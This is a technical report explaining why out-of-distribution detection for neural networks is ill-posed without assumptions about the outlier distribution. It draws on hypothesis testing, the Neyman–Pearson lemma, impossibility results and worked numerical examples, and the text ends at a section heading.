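# Why out-of-distribution detection is ill-posed without specifying what outliers look like

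## Out-of-distribution detection as a statistical test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine learning model that come from a different source than its training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish. Similarly, a self-driving car should hand control to the driver in a scene unlike anything in its training data. Neural networks don't detect such inputs by default. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

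Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether one can predict that a test example comes "from a different distribution from the training data". This question involves two distributions but specifies only the training distribution. People who build detectors usually have plenty of training data but little idea where the outliers will come from, which causes most of the difficulties in out-of-distribution detection.

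### Scores, thresholds and errors

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write the task as a hypothesis test. Let $P$ be the in-distribution, the source of the training data, and let $Q$ be the outlier distribution, the source of the inputs to detect. For a single input $x$ the competing hypotheses are

$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A: x \sim Q \ \text{ for some } Q \neq P.$$

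The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that $x$ was drawn from $P$, and the test rejects it only if $x$ is strong enough evidence against it. Statisticians have long had tests for whether data follow a stated distribution, but those tests normally use many observations. A deployed classifier needs an answer for each input as it arrives, so the OOD test has a sample of size one. The alternative hypothesis is also very broad, since it includes every distribution other than $P$.

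A detector assigns each input $x$ a numerical score and flags $x$ as OOD if the score falls below a threshold. The score can be any real-valued function of $x$. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, used the largest class probability in a classifier's output.

The test errs when it flags an input from $P$ (a false alarm) or passes an input from $Q$ (a miss). The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, and the power is the share of outliers it flags. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and four outliers score 6, 4, 2 and 1.

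| Flag scores below | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 6.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Raising the threshold increases both power and the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against false alarm rate over all thresholds, and the area under it is called the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random outlier, with ties counting one half. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, of which the score orders 17 correctly (the in-distribution 5 is below the outlier 6, and the in-distribution 3 is below the outliers 6 and 4), so the AUROC is 0.85. A score that ignores its input has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, outliers tend to score above in-distribution inputs. Zhang and colleagues point to standard pairs of image sets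 on which detectors that use a generative model's likelihood do worse than chance.

The AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel note. If 10 in 1,000 inputs are outliers, the detector in the middle row of the table catches 7 or 8 of them and raises 198 false alarms.

Measuring the two error rates also requires different information. Anyone with held-out training data can measure the false alarm rate and set the threshold to keep it at, say, 5%, but the power is undefined until someone specifies a $Q$. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) illustrates this with a null hypothesis drawn as a cluster of points on a plane, two alternatives drawn as two other clusters, and four possible rejection regions. If the null gives all four regions the same probability, the four tests have the same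 false alarm rate but differ in power. A circle around one alternative's cluster detects that alternative and can miss the other almost entirely.

The meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR" (false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) depends on which inputs a paper counts as positives. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as the positives, so their true positive rate is the power. Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly count in-distribution inputs as the positives, and so do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, whose main metric is the FPR at 95% TPR. In their usage it is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) equates this with one minus the power at a false alarm rate of 5%. So when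 Liang and colleagues cut the figure from 34.7% to 4.3% for one network and one set of outliers, the power rose from 65.3% to 95.7%. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, count outliers as the positives, so their FPR at 95% TPR is the false alarm rate needed to catch 95% of the outliers. The two versions of the metric come from different ends of the ROC curve and should not be compared. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

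### The best test against one known source

If $Q$ is known, the best detector is known too. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the densities of $P$ and $Q$, meaning probability per unit of volume around $x$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns the problem of maximising power while holding the false alarm rate to a level $\alpha$:

$$\max_{R}\ Q(R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(R) \le \alpha,$$

where $R$ is the set of inputs that the detector flags. The solution is to threshold the likelihood ratio,

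$$\text{flag } x \text{ when } \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} < k,$$

with $k$ chosen so that the false alarm rate comes out at $\alpha$ (and a coin toss for inputs exactly at the threshold, if that is the only way to hit $\alpha$).

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio region with any other region that has the same false alarm rate. A region's false alarm rate is its probability under $P$, and its power is its probability under $Q$. Every input the other region drops from the likelihood-ratio region has $q(x) > p(x)/k$, and every input it adds has $q(x) \le p(x)/k$. The dropped and added parts have equal probability under $P$, so the other region can't have more power and in general has less.

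Since the ratio gives the most power at every false alarm rate, it also has the largest possible AUROC against that $Q$, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out. They reach the same score from Bayes' rule. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs are outliers, then

$$\Pr(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}},$$

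which falls as $p(x)/q(x)$ rises. Many papers write the ratio upside down, as $q(x)/p(x)$, and flag large values. The test is identical.

The outlier density $q$ is hard to specify. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that the true $q$ would have to cover every class absent from the training set, so in practice a collection of stand-in outliers takes its place.

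### Models that report a likelihood

The other half of the ratio looks easier to estimate, since there are samples from $P$. A classifier is a poor tool for estimating it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently give an aeroplane one of those labels, because nothing in its training required features that distinguish both animals from aeroplanes. A deep generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and some kinds give a number for how probable an input is, which OOD papers call the likelihood. (In statistics the word properly means a function of the model's parameters with the data held fixed, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.) Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images, so the obvious detector uses $\log p_\theta(x)$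 as its score, where $\theta$ is the trained parameters, and flags low values.

Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$. A network predicts each value from the ones before it, and the likelihood is the product of those predictions,

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The autoregressive models in this literature assign probabilities to discrete pixel values. Normalizing flows are continuous. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that carries an image to a vector of the same length, and training makes those vectors follow a simple density $p_Z$, usually a Gaussian. The likelihood is

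$$p_\theta(x) = p_Z(f(x)) \cdot \left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes volume near $x$. A variational autoencoder generates an image from a random code $z$, usually much shorter than the image. Its likelihood is an average over every code that might have produced $x$, $\int p_\theta(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which is too expensive to compute, so a second network proposes plausible codes and the model reports a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$.

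Likelihoods of images are absurdly small numbers, so papers convert them to bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{d}.$$

Lower bits per dimension mean higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each pixel value would need 8 bits per dimension. For a colour image with $d = 3{,}072$ values, a gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension is a gap of 307 bits in total, or a factor of about $10^{92}$ in likelihood.

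Four image sets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. Researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 and test against SVHN, or train on Fashion-MNIST and test against MNIST. The images in each pair have the same size (3,072 values for colour, 784 for greyscale), so one model can score both sets. Generative models trained this way are known to give the unrelated SVHN and MNIST images the higher likelihood.

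### Rare points and points from somewhere else

Whether an input is rare under $P$ is a different question from whether it came from a distribution other than $P$. Zhang and Wischik show the difference with a one-dimensional example. Let $P$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. Outliers from $Q$ land close to 0, where the density of $P$ is highest, so they are not rare under $P$. About one in twenty samples from $P$ itself falls beyond ±1.96, and these samples are rare even though they are in-distribution.

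At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that flags low density flags everything beyond ±1.96. These values are more than nineteen standard deviations from the mean of $Q$, so the detector's power is practically zero. Its AUROC is about 0.06. The likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is smallest at 0, so the optimal test instead flags values between −0.063 and 0.063. At the same false alarm rate, it catches about 47% of the outliers, and no score can do better because the two distributions overlap. Both detectors use the exact density of $P$, but only the likelihood ratio also uses $Q$.

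Looking for rare points is a legitimate task, and it is roughly what people mean by anomaly or outlier detection. The survey by Yang and colleagues treats outlier detection as a separate task, in which the algorithm has access to all the observations, takes the majority as normal and picks out the ones that differ, for instance to clean a dataset. Li and colleagues note that an input in a low-density region of the training distribution need not signal a distribution shift. Neyman and Pearson were uneasy about inferring a different cause from rarity alone, since every exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero. The OOD literature nevertheless tends to call any input from $Q$ an outlier, even if it falls in a high-density region of the training distribution, and this report does the same for convenience.

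### New classes and changed conditions

"Somewhere else" is ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In a semantic shift the labels change, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane and has no correct answer available. In a covariate shift the input distribution changes but the set of labels doesn't, as when a classifier receives typed characters instead of handwritten ones, or cartoons instead of photographs. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) gives a milder case, a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar viewpoint. This breaks the assumption that test inputs follow the training distribution, yet few people would call such an input novel.

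Most OOD researchers aim to detect semantic shift, and they usually want the classifier to handle covariate shift instead of rejecting it, so that a cartoon cat is still classified as a cat. But Yang and colleagues also mention medical imaging, where a cautious developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. The hypothesis test above doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of shift, since its alternative includes every $Q \neq P$. Whether a detector should flag images from a new hospital scanner depends on its purpose, and the training images contain no information about that.

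### What "ill-posed" means here

In mathematics, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data cause only small changes in the solution. Otherwise, it is ill-posed. Without a specified outlier distribution $Q$, OOD detection fails the uniqueness condition because the given data do not determine which inputs to flag.

Suppose $P$ produces three kinds of input, $a$ 5% of the time, $b$ 5% of the time and $c$ 90% of the time, and the detector's builder knows this exactly. The false alarm rate may not exceed 5%. If the outlier distribution $Q$ is 80% $a$, 10% $b$ and 10% $c$, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test flags $a$, with a power of 80%. If $Q$ is instead 10% $a$, 80% $b$ and 10% $c$, the most powerful test flags $b$, and flagging $a$ has a power of only 10%. Nothing about $P$ favours either choice, and more training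 data can't help because $P$ is already known exactly. Flagging half of the $a$'s and half of the $b$'s has a power of 45% in both cases. This hedge is optimal against an even mixture of the two outlier distributions, so it also amounts to an assumption about $Q$.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and conclude that the task is impossible without some constraint on the outliers. Shafaei and colleagues face the same problem when they consider giving a classifier a "None" class for all foreign inputs. Someone has to decide whether "None" covers every possible array of pixel values or only natural photographs, because the training set is compatible with both.

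## No detector works against every kind of outlier

Even if a detector's builder knows $P$ exactly and has unlimited computing power, some outlier distributions will get past the detector, and constructing one takes a single step.

### Outliers inside the accepted region

A detector splits the input space into a region it flags and a region $A$ it accepts. At a false alarm rate of 5%, $P(A) = 0.95$. Let $Q$ be $P$ restricted to $A$, which we can sample by drawing inputs from $P$ and discarding any the detector would flag. Every outlier from $Q$ lands in $A$, so the detector has zero power against $Q$. The same construction works against any detector that accepts some of what $P$ produces.

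Missing this particular $Q$ seems harmless because it is almost the same as $P$ (its density is $p(x)/0.95$ inside $A$ and zero outside). But the detector also has zero power against every other distribution that stays inside $A$, including some that are very different from $P$, such as one that always produces the same accepted input.

Letting the detector flag inputs at random helps only a little. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) analyses a game between a learner, who designs the detector, and an adversary, who picks $Q$ after seeing it. The learner chooses a probability $r(x)$ of flagging each input $x$, and the average of $r$ under $P$ may not exceed the permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$. So $r$ must be $\alpha$ or lower on some of the inputs that $P$ produces, and the adversary puts all of $Q$ there. No detector can therefore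 guarantee a power above $\alpha$, and the learner can guarantee $\alpha$ by flagging every input with probability $\alpha$. For a learner who may not randomise, El-Yaniv and Nisenson conclude that "absolutely nothing can be achieved".

The argument does not apply to inputs that $P$ can never produce. Flagging those causes no false alarms, so a learner who knows the support of $P$ should flag everything outside it. Inside the support, $r$ can exceed $\alpha$ in one place only if it falls below $\alpha$ somewhere else, so any detector that beats the biased coin against some outliers must do worse than the coin against others.

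### Different outliers need different rejection regions

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the learner to an investor with a budget of $\alpha$. Flagging input $i$ is like buying an asset at price $p_i$, its probability under $P$, and selling it at price $q_i$, its probability under $Q$. The investor should buy the assets with the highest ratio $q_i/p_i$ until the budget runs out, which is the likelihood-ratio test again. But the learner has to choose which inputs to flag before the adversary chooses $Q$.

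As a one-dimensional example, let $P$ have density $p(x) = 2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so that an input falls below $t$ with probability $t^2$, and allow a false alarm rate of 4%. The learner could flag $x$ below 0.2, which has probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$ under $P$, or $x$ above 0.98, which has probability $1 - 0.98^2 \approx 0.04$. The table gives the power against three outlier distributions of these two tests, a test with a 2% false alarm rate at each end, and the biased coin.

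| Test at a 4% false alarm rate | Uniform, $q = 1$ | $q = 2(1-x)$ | $q = 3x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag $x$ below 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Flag $x$ above 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.059 |
| Flag $x$ below 0.141 or above 0.990 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| Flag at random | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ equals $2x$ for the uniform outliers and $x/(1-x)$ for $q = 2(1-x)$. Both ratios increase with $x$, so flagging $x$ below 0.2 is the most powerful test against either kind of outlier. For $q = 3x^2$ the ratio is $2/(3x)$, which decreases with $x$, so the most powerful test flags values near 1. No single test is best against both the uniform outliers and those drawn from $3x^2$.

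The low-end test is also five times worse than the coin against $3x^2$: it catches 0.8% of these outliers and raises false alarms on 4% of ordinary inputs. Splitting the false-alarm budget doesn't raise the power to the coin's 4%. However, $3x^2$ resembles $2x$ so closely that even the best test against it has a power of only 5.9%. "Uniform" here means uniform in $x$, which is a choice of coordinate, since $P$ is uniform in $y = x^2$.

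### Averaging over possible outliers

A builder who can't name one $Q$ might still list several candidates $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, attach a weight $w_i$ to each, and look for the test with the highest average power. If $F$ is the region the test flags, that average is

$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i(F) = \Big(\sum_i w_i Q_i\Big)(F).$$

The right-hand side is the power against a single distribution, the mixture of the candidates. Choosing a prior over outlier distributions therefore amounts to choosing one $Q$, and the likelihood-ratio test against that $Q$ has the best average power. With equal weights on the three candidates in the table, the mixture has density $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x + x^2$ and the best test flags $x$ below 0.2. Its average power is 0.19, but its power against $3x^2$ is only 0.008, even though the builder gave $3x^2$ a third of the weight.

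If the mixture equals $P$, the right-hand side becomes $P(F)$, so every test's average power equals its false alarm rate. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives a small example in which $P$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the outliers are uniform on either the left half or the right half. An even mixture of the halves is $P$, so a 5% test with 10% power against one half has zero power against the other. The same thing happens when $P$ has density $2x$, which is the average of the densities $3x^2$ and $4x - 3x^2$. Flagging $x$ below 0.2 has power 0.008 against the first and 0.072 against the second, and their average is the false alarm rate, 0.04.

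Putting a Dirichlet prior on the outlier distribution doesn't remove the need to specify what outliers look like. Statisticians often use this prior, a probability distribution over distributions that scatters them around a chosen mean, to describe an unknown distribution. If a builder who knows only $P$ centres the prior on $P$, no detector has an average power above chance. Centring it on another distribution means choosing that one as the outlier distribution.

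### Inputs that share a score

If $Q$ is $P$ restricted to the accepted region, the detector misses it at the chosen threshold, but a higher threshold would flag some of $Q$. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a detector can also fail at every threshold. Let $\phi$ be any score, which may use exact knowledge of $P$. Suppose that, with positive probability under $P$, the value of $\phi(x)$ does not determine $x$, meaning that $P$ can produce different inputs with the same score. Then there is a distribution $Q \neq P$ against which the power equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and the AUROC is 0.5.

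The proof moves probability between inputs that have the same score. Suppose $P$ produces $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.3 each and $c$ and $d$ with probability 0.2 each, and suppose $a$ and $b$ both score 2 while $c$ and $d$ both score 1. Halving the probability of $a$ and then rescaling $a$ and $b$ so that they again add up to 0.6 gives a new distribution $Q$, which produces $a$ with probability 0.2 and $b$ with probability 0.4. Under both distributions, the score is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so whatever rule the detector applies to the score, it flags samples from $Q$ exactly as often as samples from $P$. The general proof does this to every set of equal-scoring inputs where it is possible, multiplying the density on part of the set by some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and then rescaling the set to its old total.

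The condition is weak. The CIFAR-10 format allows $2^{24576}$ images, but a 64-bit score has at most $2^{64}$ values, so some images must share a score if $P$ can produce more than $2^{64}$ different ones. The condition fails in the one-dimensional example above, where the density $2x$ takes each value only once. The low-end test there still has zero power against any distribution that lies entirely above 0.2, because the argument from the accepted region doesn't depend on inputs sharing scores.

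*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) restates the proposition and extends it to two different outlier distributions. Within each set of inputs with equal scores, it reduces the weight of one part to get $Q_1$ and the weight of the remaining part to get $Q_2$, so that $P$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ all have the same distribution of scores. The paper mainly aims to tell kinds of outliers apart. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, standard detectors separated several outlier sets from it well, but the scores of the different outlier sets overlapped heavily. The paper proposes computing many numbers per input by measuring how the output of a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into data in small steps) changes along the way. Using several numbers leaves fewer inputs indistinguishable, and in the experiments this helped identify the type of outlier.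 It can't provide a detector for every $Q$, though, because the final decision is still to flag or accept, and outliers can come from inside the accepted region.

### A missed distribution that a simple check catches

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their proposition in two dimensions. $P$ is a Gaussian centred at the origin with independent coordinates of variance 1, and the score is the exact log density,

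$$\log p(x_1, x_2) = -\log 2\pi - \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}.$$

The density $p(x)$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so all points on a circle around the origin have the same density. Moving points along these circles gives two outlier distributions, $Q$ and $R$. A sample from $Q$ is a point drawn from $P$, with the sign of $x_2$ flipped if the point lies in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant, so $Q$ has points only in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants. A sample from $R$ is a point drawn from $P$ and moved to a point $(z, z)$ on the diagonal, where $z^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. Neither change alters a point's distance from the origin, so $P$, $Q$ and $R$ have identical distributions of log density, and any detector that uses only $p(x)$ is at chance against both $Q$ and $R$.

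Yet $R$ looks obviously different from $P$ in a scatter plot. A check that flags points whose two coordinates are equal catches every outlier from $R$, and $P$ produces such a point with probability zero, so the check has 100% power and no false alarms. $Q$ is harder to detect because $P$ also produces points in the half of the plane that $Q$ occupies. The best test flags only points in that half, the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, and its power is twice its false alarm rate, for example 10% power at a 5% false alarm rate.

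Every score fails to detect some $Q$ (Proposition 1), but which $Q$ it fails on depends on the score. Every $Q$ different from $P$ has a score that detects it, because the likelihood-ratio test has more power than the coin. For example, someone who has seen a few outliers from $R$ can write a one-line detector for them. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that no method can guarantee performance beyond chance without assumptions about the outliers. This has to be read as a claim about guarantees, since a method can still beat chance on particular outliers.

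Adding the check "are both coordinates equal?" to the density score detects $R$ without adding false alarms, and the same approach works for a thousand lines. But $R$ has a counterpart in every direction. Let $R_\theta$ have the same distances from the origin as $P$, with every point on the ray at angle $\theta$. Flagging that ray detects $R_\theta$ perfectly, but flagging every ray flags the whole plane. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be any angle, the mixture of the $R_\theta$ is exactly $P$, so every detector's average power over these outliers equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

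### Are the missed outliers contrived?

One objection with some merit is that nobody will ever meet $R$ in practice. People care about inputs such as selfies sent to food classifiers, and a distribution built to defeat one particular score is no evidence about those. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute the well-known failures on images to estimation error, not to distributions like $R$. The impossibility argument alone doesn't show how often a detector will fail in use.

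A weaker version of the complaint is that the missed distributions are all close to $P$, so that missing them does little damage. This is wrong. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region, and it runs from 0 to 1. $R$ is at distance 1 from the Gaussian $P$, as far away as possible. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* also considers outliers with density $1 + \sin(2\pi n x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, where $P$ is uniform. All of these are equally far from $P$, at a distance of about 0.32. A 5% test built for one particular $n$ has a power of about 10%. For a single test used against all of them, Bessel's inequality (a function has only a limited amount of variance to share among orthogonal waves) gives

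$$\sum_{n} (\text{power}_n - \alpha)^2 \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the right-hand side is about 0.024, so the test can have a power of 7.5% or more against at most 38 values of $n$. Against nearly all other values, its power is indistinguishable from the coin's.

A detector can also miss ordinary outliers that nobody designed to evade it. Li and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 classes aeroplane, cat and truck and tried to detect photographs of dogs. Their score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features normally vary. Its AUROC was 0.537 because the network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A score based on other features might well catch dogs, just as the check for equal coordinates catches $R$.

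Their larger experiments show that tuning a detector for one set of outliers can make it worse at detecting others. Using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they restricted the detector to the feature directions that worked best for a given outlier set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing these directions required access to the outliers. For one network, the 32 directions suited to ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other object classes, improved detection of that set but considerably worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist, two other common test sets. This is roughly the trade-off in the $2x$ table, but with real photographs.

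In security applications, an opponent actually chooses $Q$. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider a system that verifies users by their behaviour. An intruder who has watched a legitimate user will imitate the user's most common actions, and might repeat them more consistently than the user does. A detector that flags rare behaviour would let this intruder in every time. If the most common action has a probability below $\alpha$, the defender could always catch this intruder by flagging that action, though this would make little sense against other intruders.

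### Testing a batch of inputs

Testing whether data come from $P$ looks much more hopeful with many observations. A batch of 10,000 inputs from $3x^2$ has a visibly different histogram from a batch drawn from $2x$. Some tests can detect any fixed $Q$ given a large enough batch, whereas no test can do this from a single input. *Universal Hypothesis Testing with Kernels* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies tests whose miss rate falls exponentially with batch size, at the fastest possible rate.

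Testing a batch doesn't make up for a bad score, however. A test that uses only the log densities of a batch from $R$ has no power at any batch size, because those log densities have exactly the same distribution as log densities from $P$. To distinguish $R$ from $P$, the test has to use the inputs themselves.

A test that eventually detects every $Q$ can still detect most of them poorly at the batch size one actually has. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, considers alternatives that move closer to $P$ as the batch grows, so that the problem stays equally hard. He proves that any test has appreciable power in only a finite number of directions away from $P$, and that its power is nearly flat in all the others. His bound on the number of good directions doesn't depend on the batch size. For example, take alternatives at a distance where a 5% test built for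 one known direction has 64% power. By his bound, a single 5% test can reach 50% power in at most 12 mutually perpendicular directions, out of infinitely many. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which alternatives their software's tests detect best, and to choose those alternatives deliberately.

Tests on batches can have guarantees that hold for many outlier distributions at once, if those distributions are restricted. Barron (1989), *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, divides the input space into roughly as many cells as there are observations and requires the outlier distribution $Q$ to differ from $P$ by at least a fixed total amount, summed over the cells. Error probabilities then shrink exponentially, uniformly over all such $Q$. The guarantee doesn't cover a $Q$ that only rearranges probability within cells, so the choice of cells is an assumption about $Q$.

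A whole-batch verdict also doesn't tell a deployed classifier which inputs to reject. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show how to get from the batch to individual inputs. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of unlabelled inputs are outliers from an unknown $Q$ and the rest come from $P$. The unlabelled inputs have density $m(x) = (1-\pi)p(x) + \pi q(x)$, so

$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

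For any $\pi > 0$, this ratio increases with $q(x)/p(x)$, so the two ratios rank inputs identically. A classifier trained to separate known in-distribution data from the unlabelled mixture therefore approximates the best possible detector for whatever $Q$ is present, without needing outlier labels or the value of $\pi$.

This is probably the best answer to the impossibility argument, and it works because the mixture contains information about $Q$. However, it can need a lot of data. In the $2x$ example, if 10% of the stream comes from $3x^2$, the share of inputs above 0.98 rises only from 4% to about 4.2%, and it takes roughly 40,000 inputs for this excess to reach two standard errors. (A test that uses the whole range of $x$ would need fewer.) If the stream contains no outliers yet, it provides no information about future ones, and Blanchard and colleagues state that progress then requires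 an assumption about $Q$. They add a small number of uniformly distributed artificial outliers to the stream, so that the method treats outliers as uniform when the stream contains no real ones.

The method also needs $P$ to stay put. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit for detectors that adjust themselves to an unlabelled stream in which $P$ may drift. If high-scoring or low-scoring inputs become more common, either the edge of the in-distribution has grown or outliers resembling that edge have arrived, and without labels the two cases produce the same data. A detector that keeps its false alarm guarantee under drift can guarantee at most a fraction

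$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the power of a detector that has the labels. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10% outliers, $\kappa$ is about 0.34. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that the outliers in its own benchmarks are far from it and allow more.

### Detectors for some outliers only

One can accept the impossibility argument and still object that it doesn't matter in practice, because nobody needs a detector that works against every kind of outlier. A factory camera has to catch scratched parts and perhaps a hand in the frame, and its owner won't care that it misses points on a diagonal line.

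Part of the answer is that a restriction on $Q$ has to be of the right kind. "Outliers are far from $P$" sounds as though it should be enough, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson found that it depends on how one measures far. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of two densities and gives different values depending on which distribution comes first:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

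Requiring $D(P\|Q)$ to be large doesn't restrict the adversary, because this divergence is infinite whenever $P$ can produce an input that $Q$ cannot. The $Q$ from the start of this section, $P$ restricted to the accepted 95%, therefore satisfies the requirement. Its $D(Q\|P)$ is only $\log(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$, so requiring $D(Q\|P)$ to be larger than that rules it out. Under that kind of constraint, El-Yaniv and Nisenson could compute the learner's best strategy and the power it guarantees.

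Research on learnability, which studies when an algorithm can find a near-optimal detector from samples, has reached similar results. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no algorithm can do so in several general settings, and gives conditions under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives algorithms for some cases, such as when the supports don't overlap and the density is smooth.

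Restricting the outliers also helps in the $2x$ example. Suppose the builder has reason to think that $q(x)/p(x)$ falls as $x$ rises, as it does for both the uniform outliers and $2(1-x)$. Then flagging $x$ below 0.2 is the most powerful 4% test against every $Q$ of this kind. The builder can't get that reason from the training data, because any sample from $P$ is compatible with outliers from $3x^2$, which violate the restriction.

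## Thresholding density assumes uniform outliers

The usual way to build a detector without specifying outliers is to estimate the density of $P$ and flag inputs where it is low. In the example with $p(x) = 2x$, this rule flags $x$ below 0.2. Although $q(x)$ does not appear in the rule, flagging low density is the likelihood-ratio test against uniform outliers, so the rule still assumes an outlier distribution. Worse, "uniform" has no fixed meaning until someone picks the coordinates used to describe the inputs.

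### A constant in the denominator

The rule goes back at least to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). A company can test a neural network before installing it, but it is hard to show that the outputs will stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of error. He took the example of a network that monitors pipelines carrying oil mixed with other fluids, measured how novel each input was, and studied how novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output.

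Zhang and Wischik present his reasoning as a choice between two hypotheses. An input comes either from $P$ or from a second distribution, about which one knows only that it should spread over a large area. The simplest candidate has the same density $c$ everywhere, and the likelihood-ratio test against it is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ when } \frac{p(x)}{c} < k, \qquad\text{that is, when } p(x) < ck.$$

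Both $c$ and $k$ are constants, so they merge into a single threshold on $p(x)$.

For images, a constant density means that every pixel value is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, so nearly all samples look like coloured static. This uniform distribution assigns every image exactly 8 bits per dimension. If a model assigns 3 bits per dimension to an image with 3072 dimensions, the image is $2^{5 \times 3072}$ times as likely under the model as under the uniform distribution. Ranking images by bits per dimension is therefore the same as ranking them by this likelihood ratio, and a threshold on the ranking is the best possible detector of static.

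Thresholding density is also optimal for any other outlier distribution $Q$ where $p(x)/q(x)$ rises whenever $p(x)$ rises, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This holds if $Q$ is a mixture of $P$ and uniform outliers, or a flattened copy of $P$ with density proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$. If $P$ is a standard Gaussian, it holds for every Gaussian with the same mean and a larger standard deviation. If the standard deviation is smaller, the ratio falls as $p(x)$ rises, which is why the density detector did worse than chance against the narrow Gaussian. More precisely, then, thresholding density assumes that outliers become more common relative to inliers as $p(x)$ falls, and uniform outliers are the standard case.

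### The smallest region that holds 95% of P

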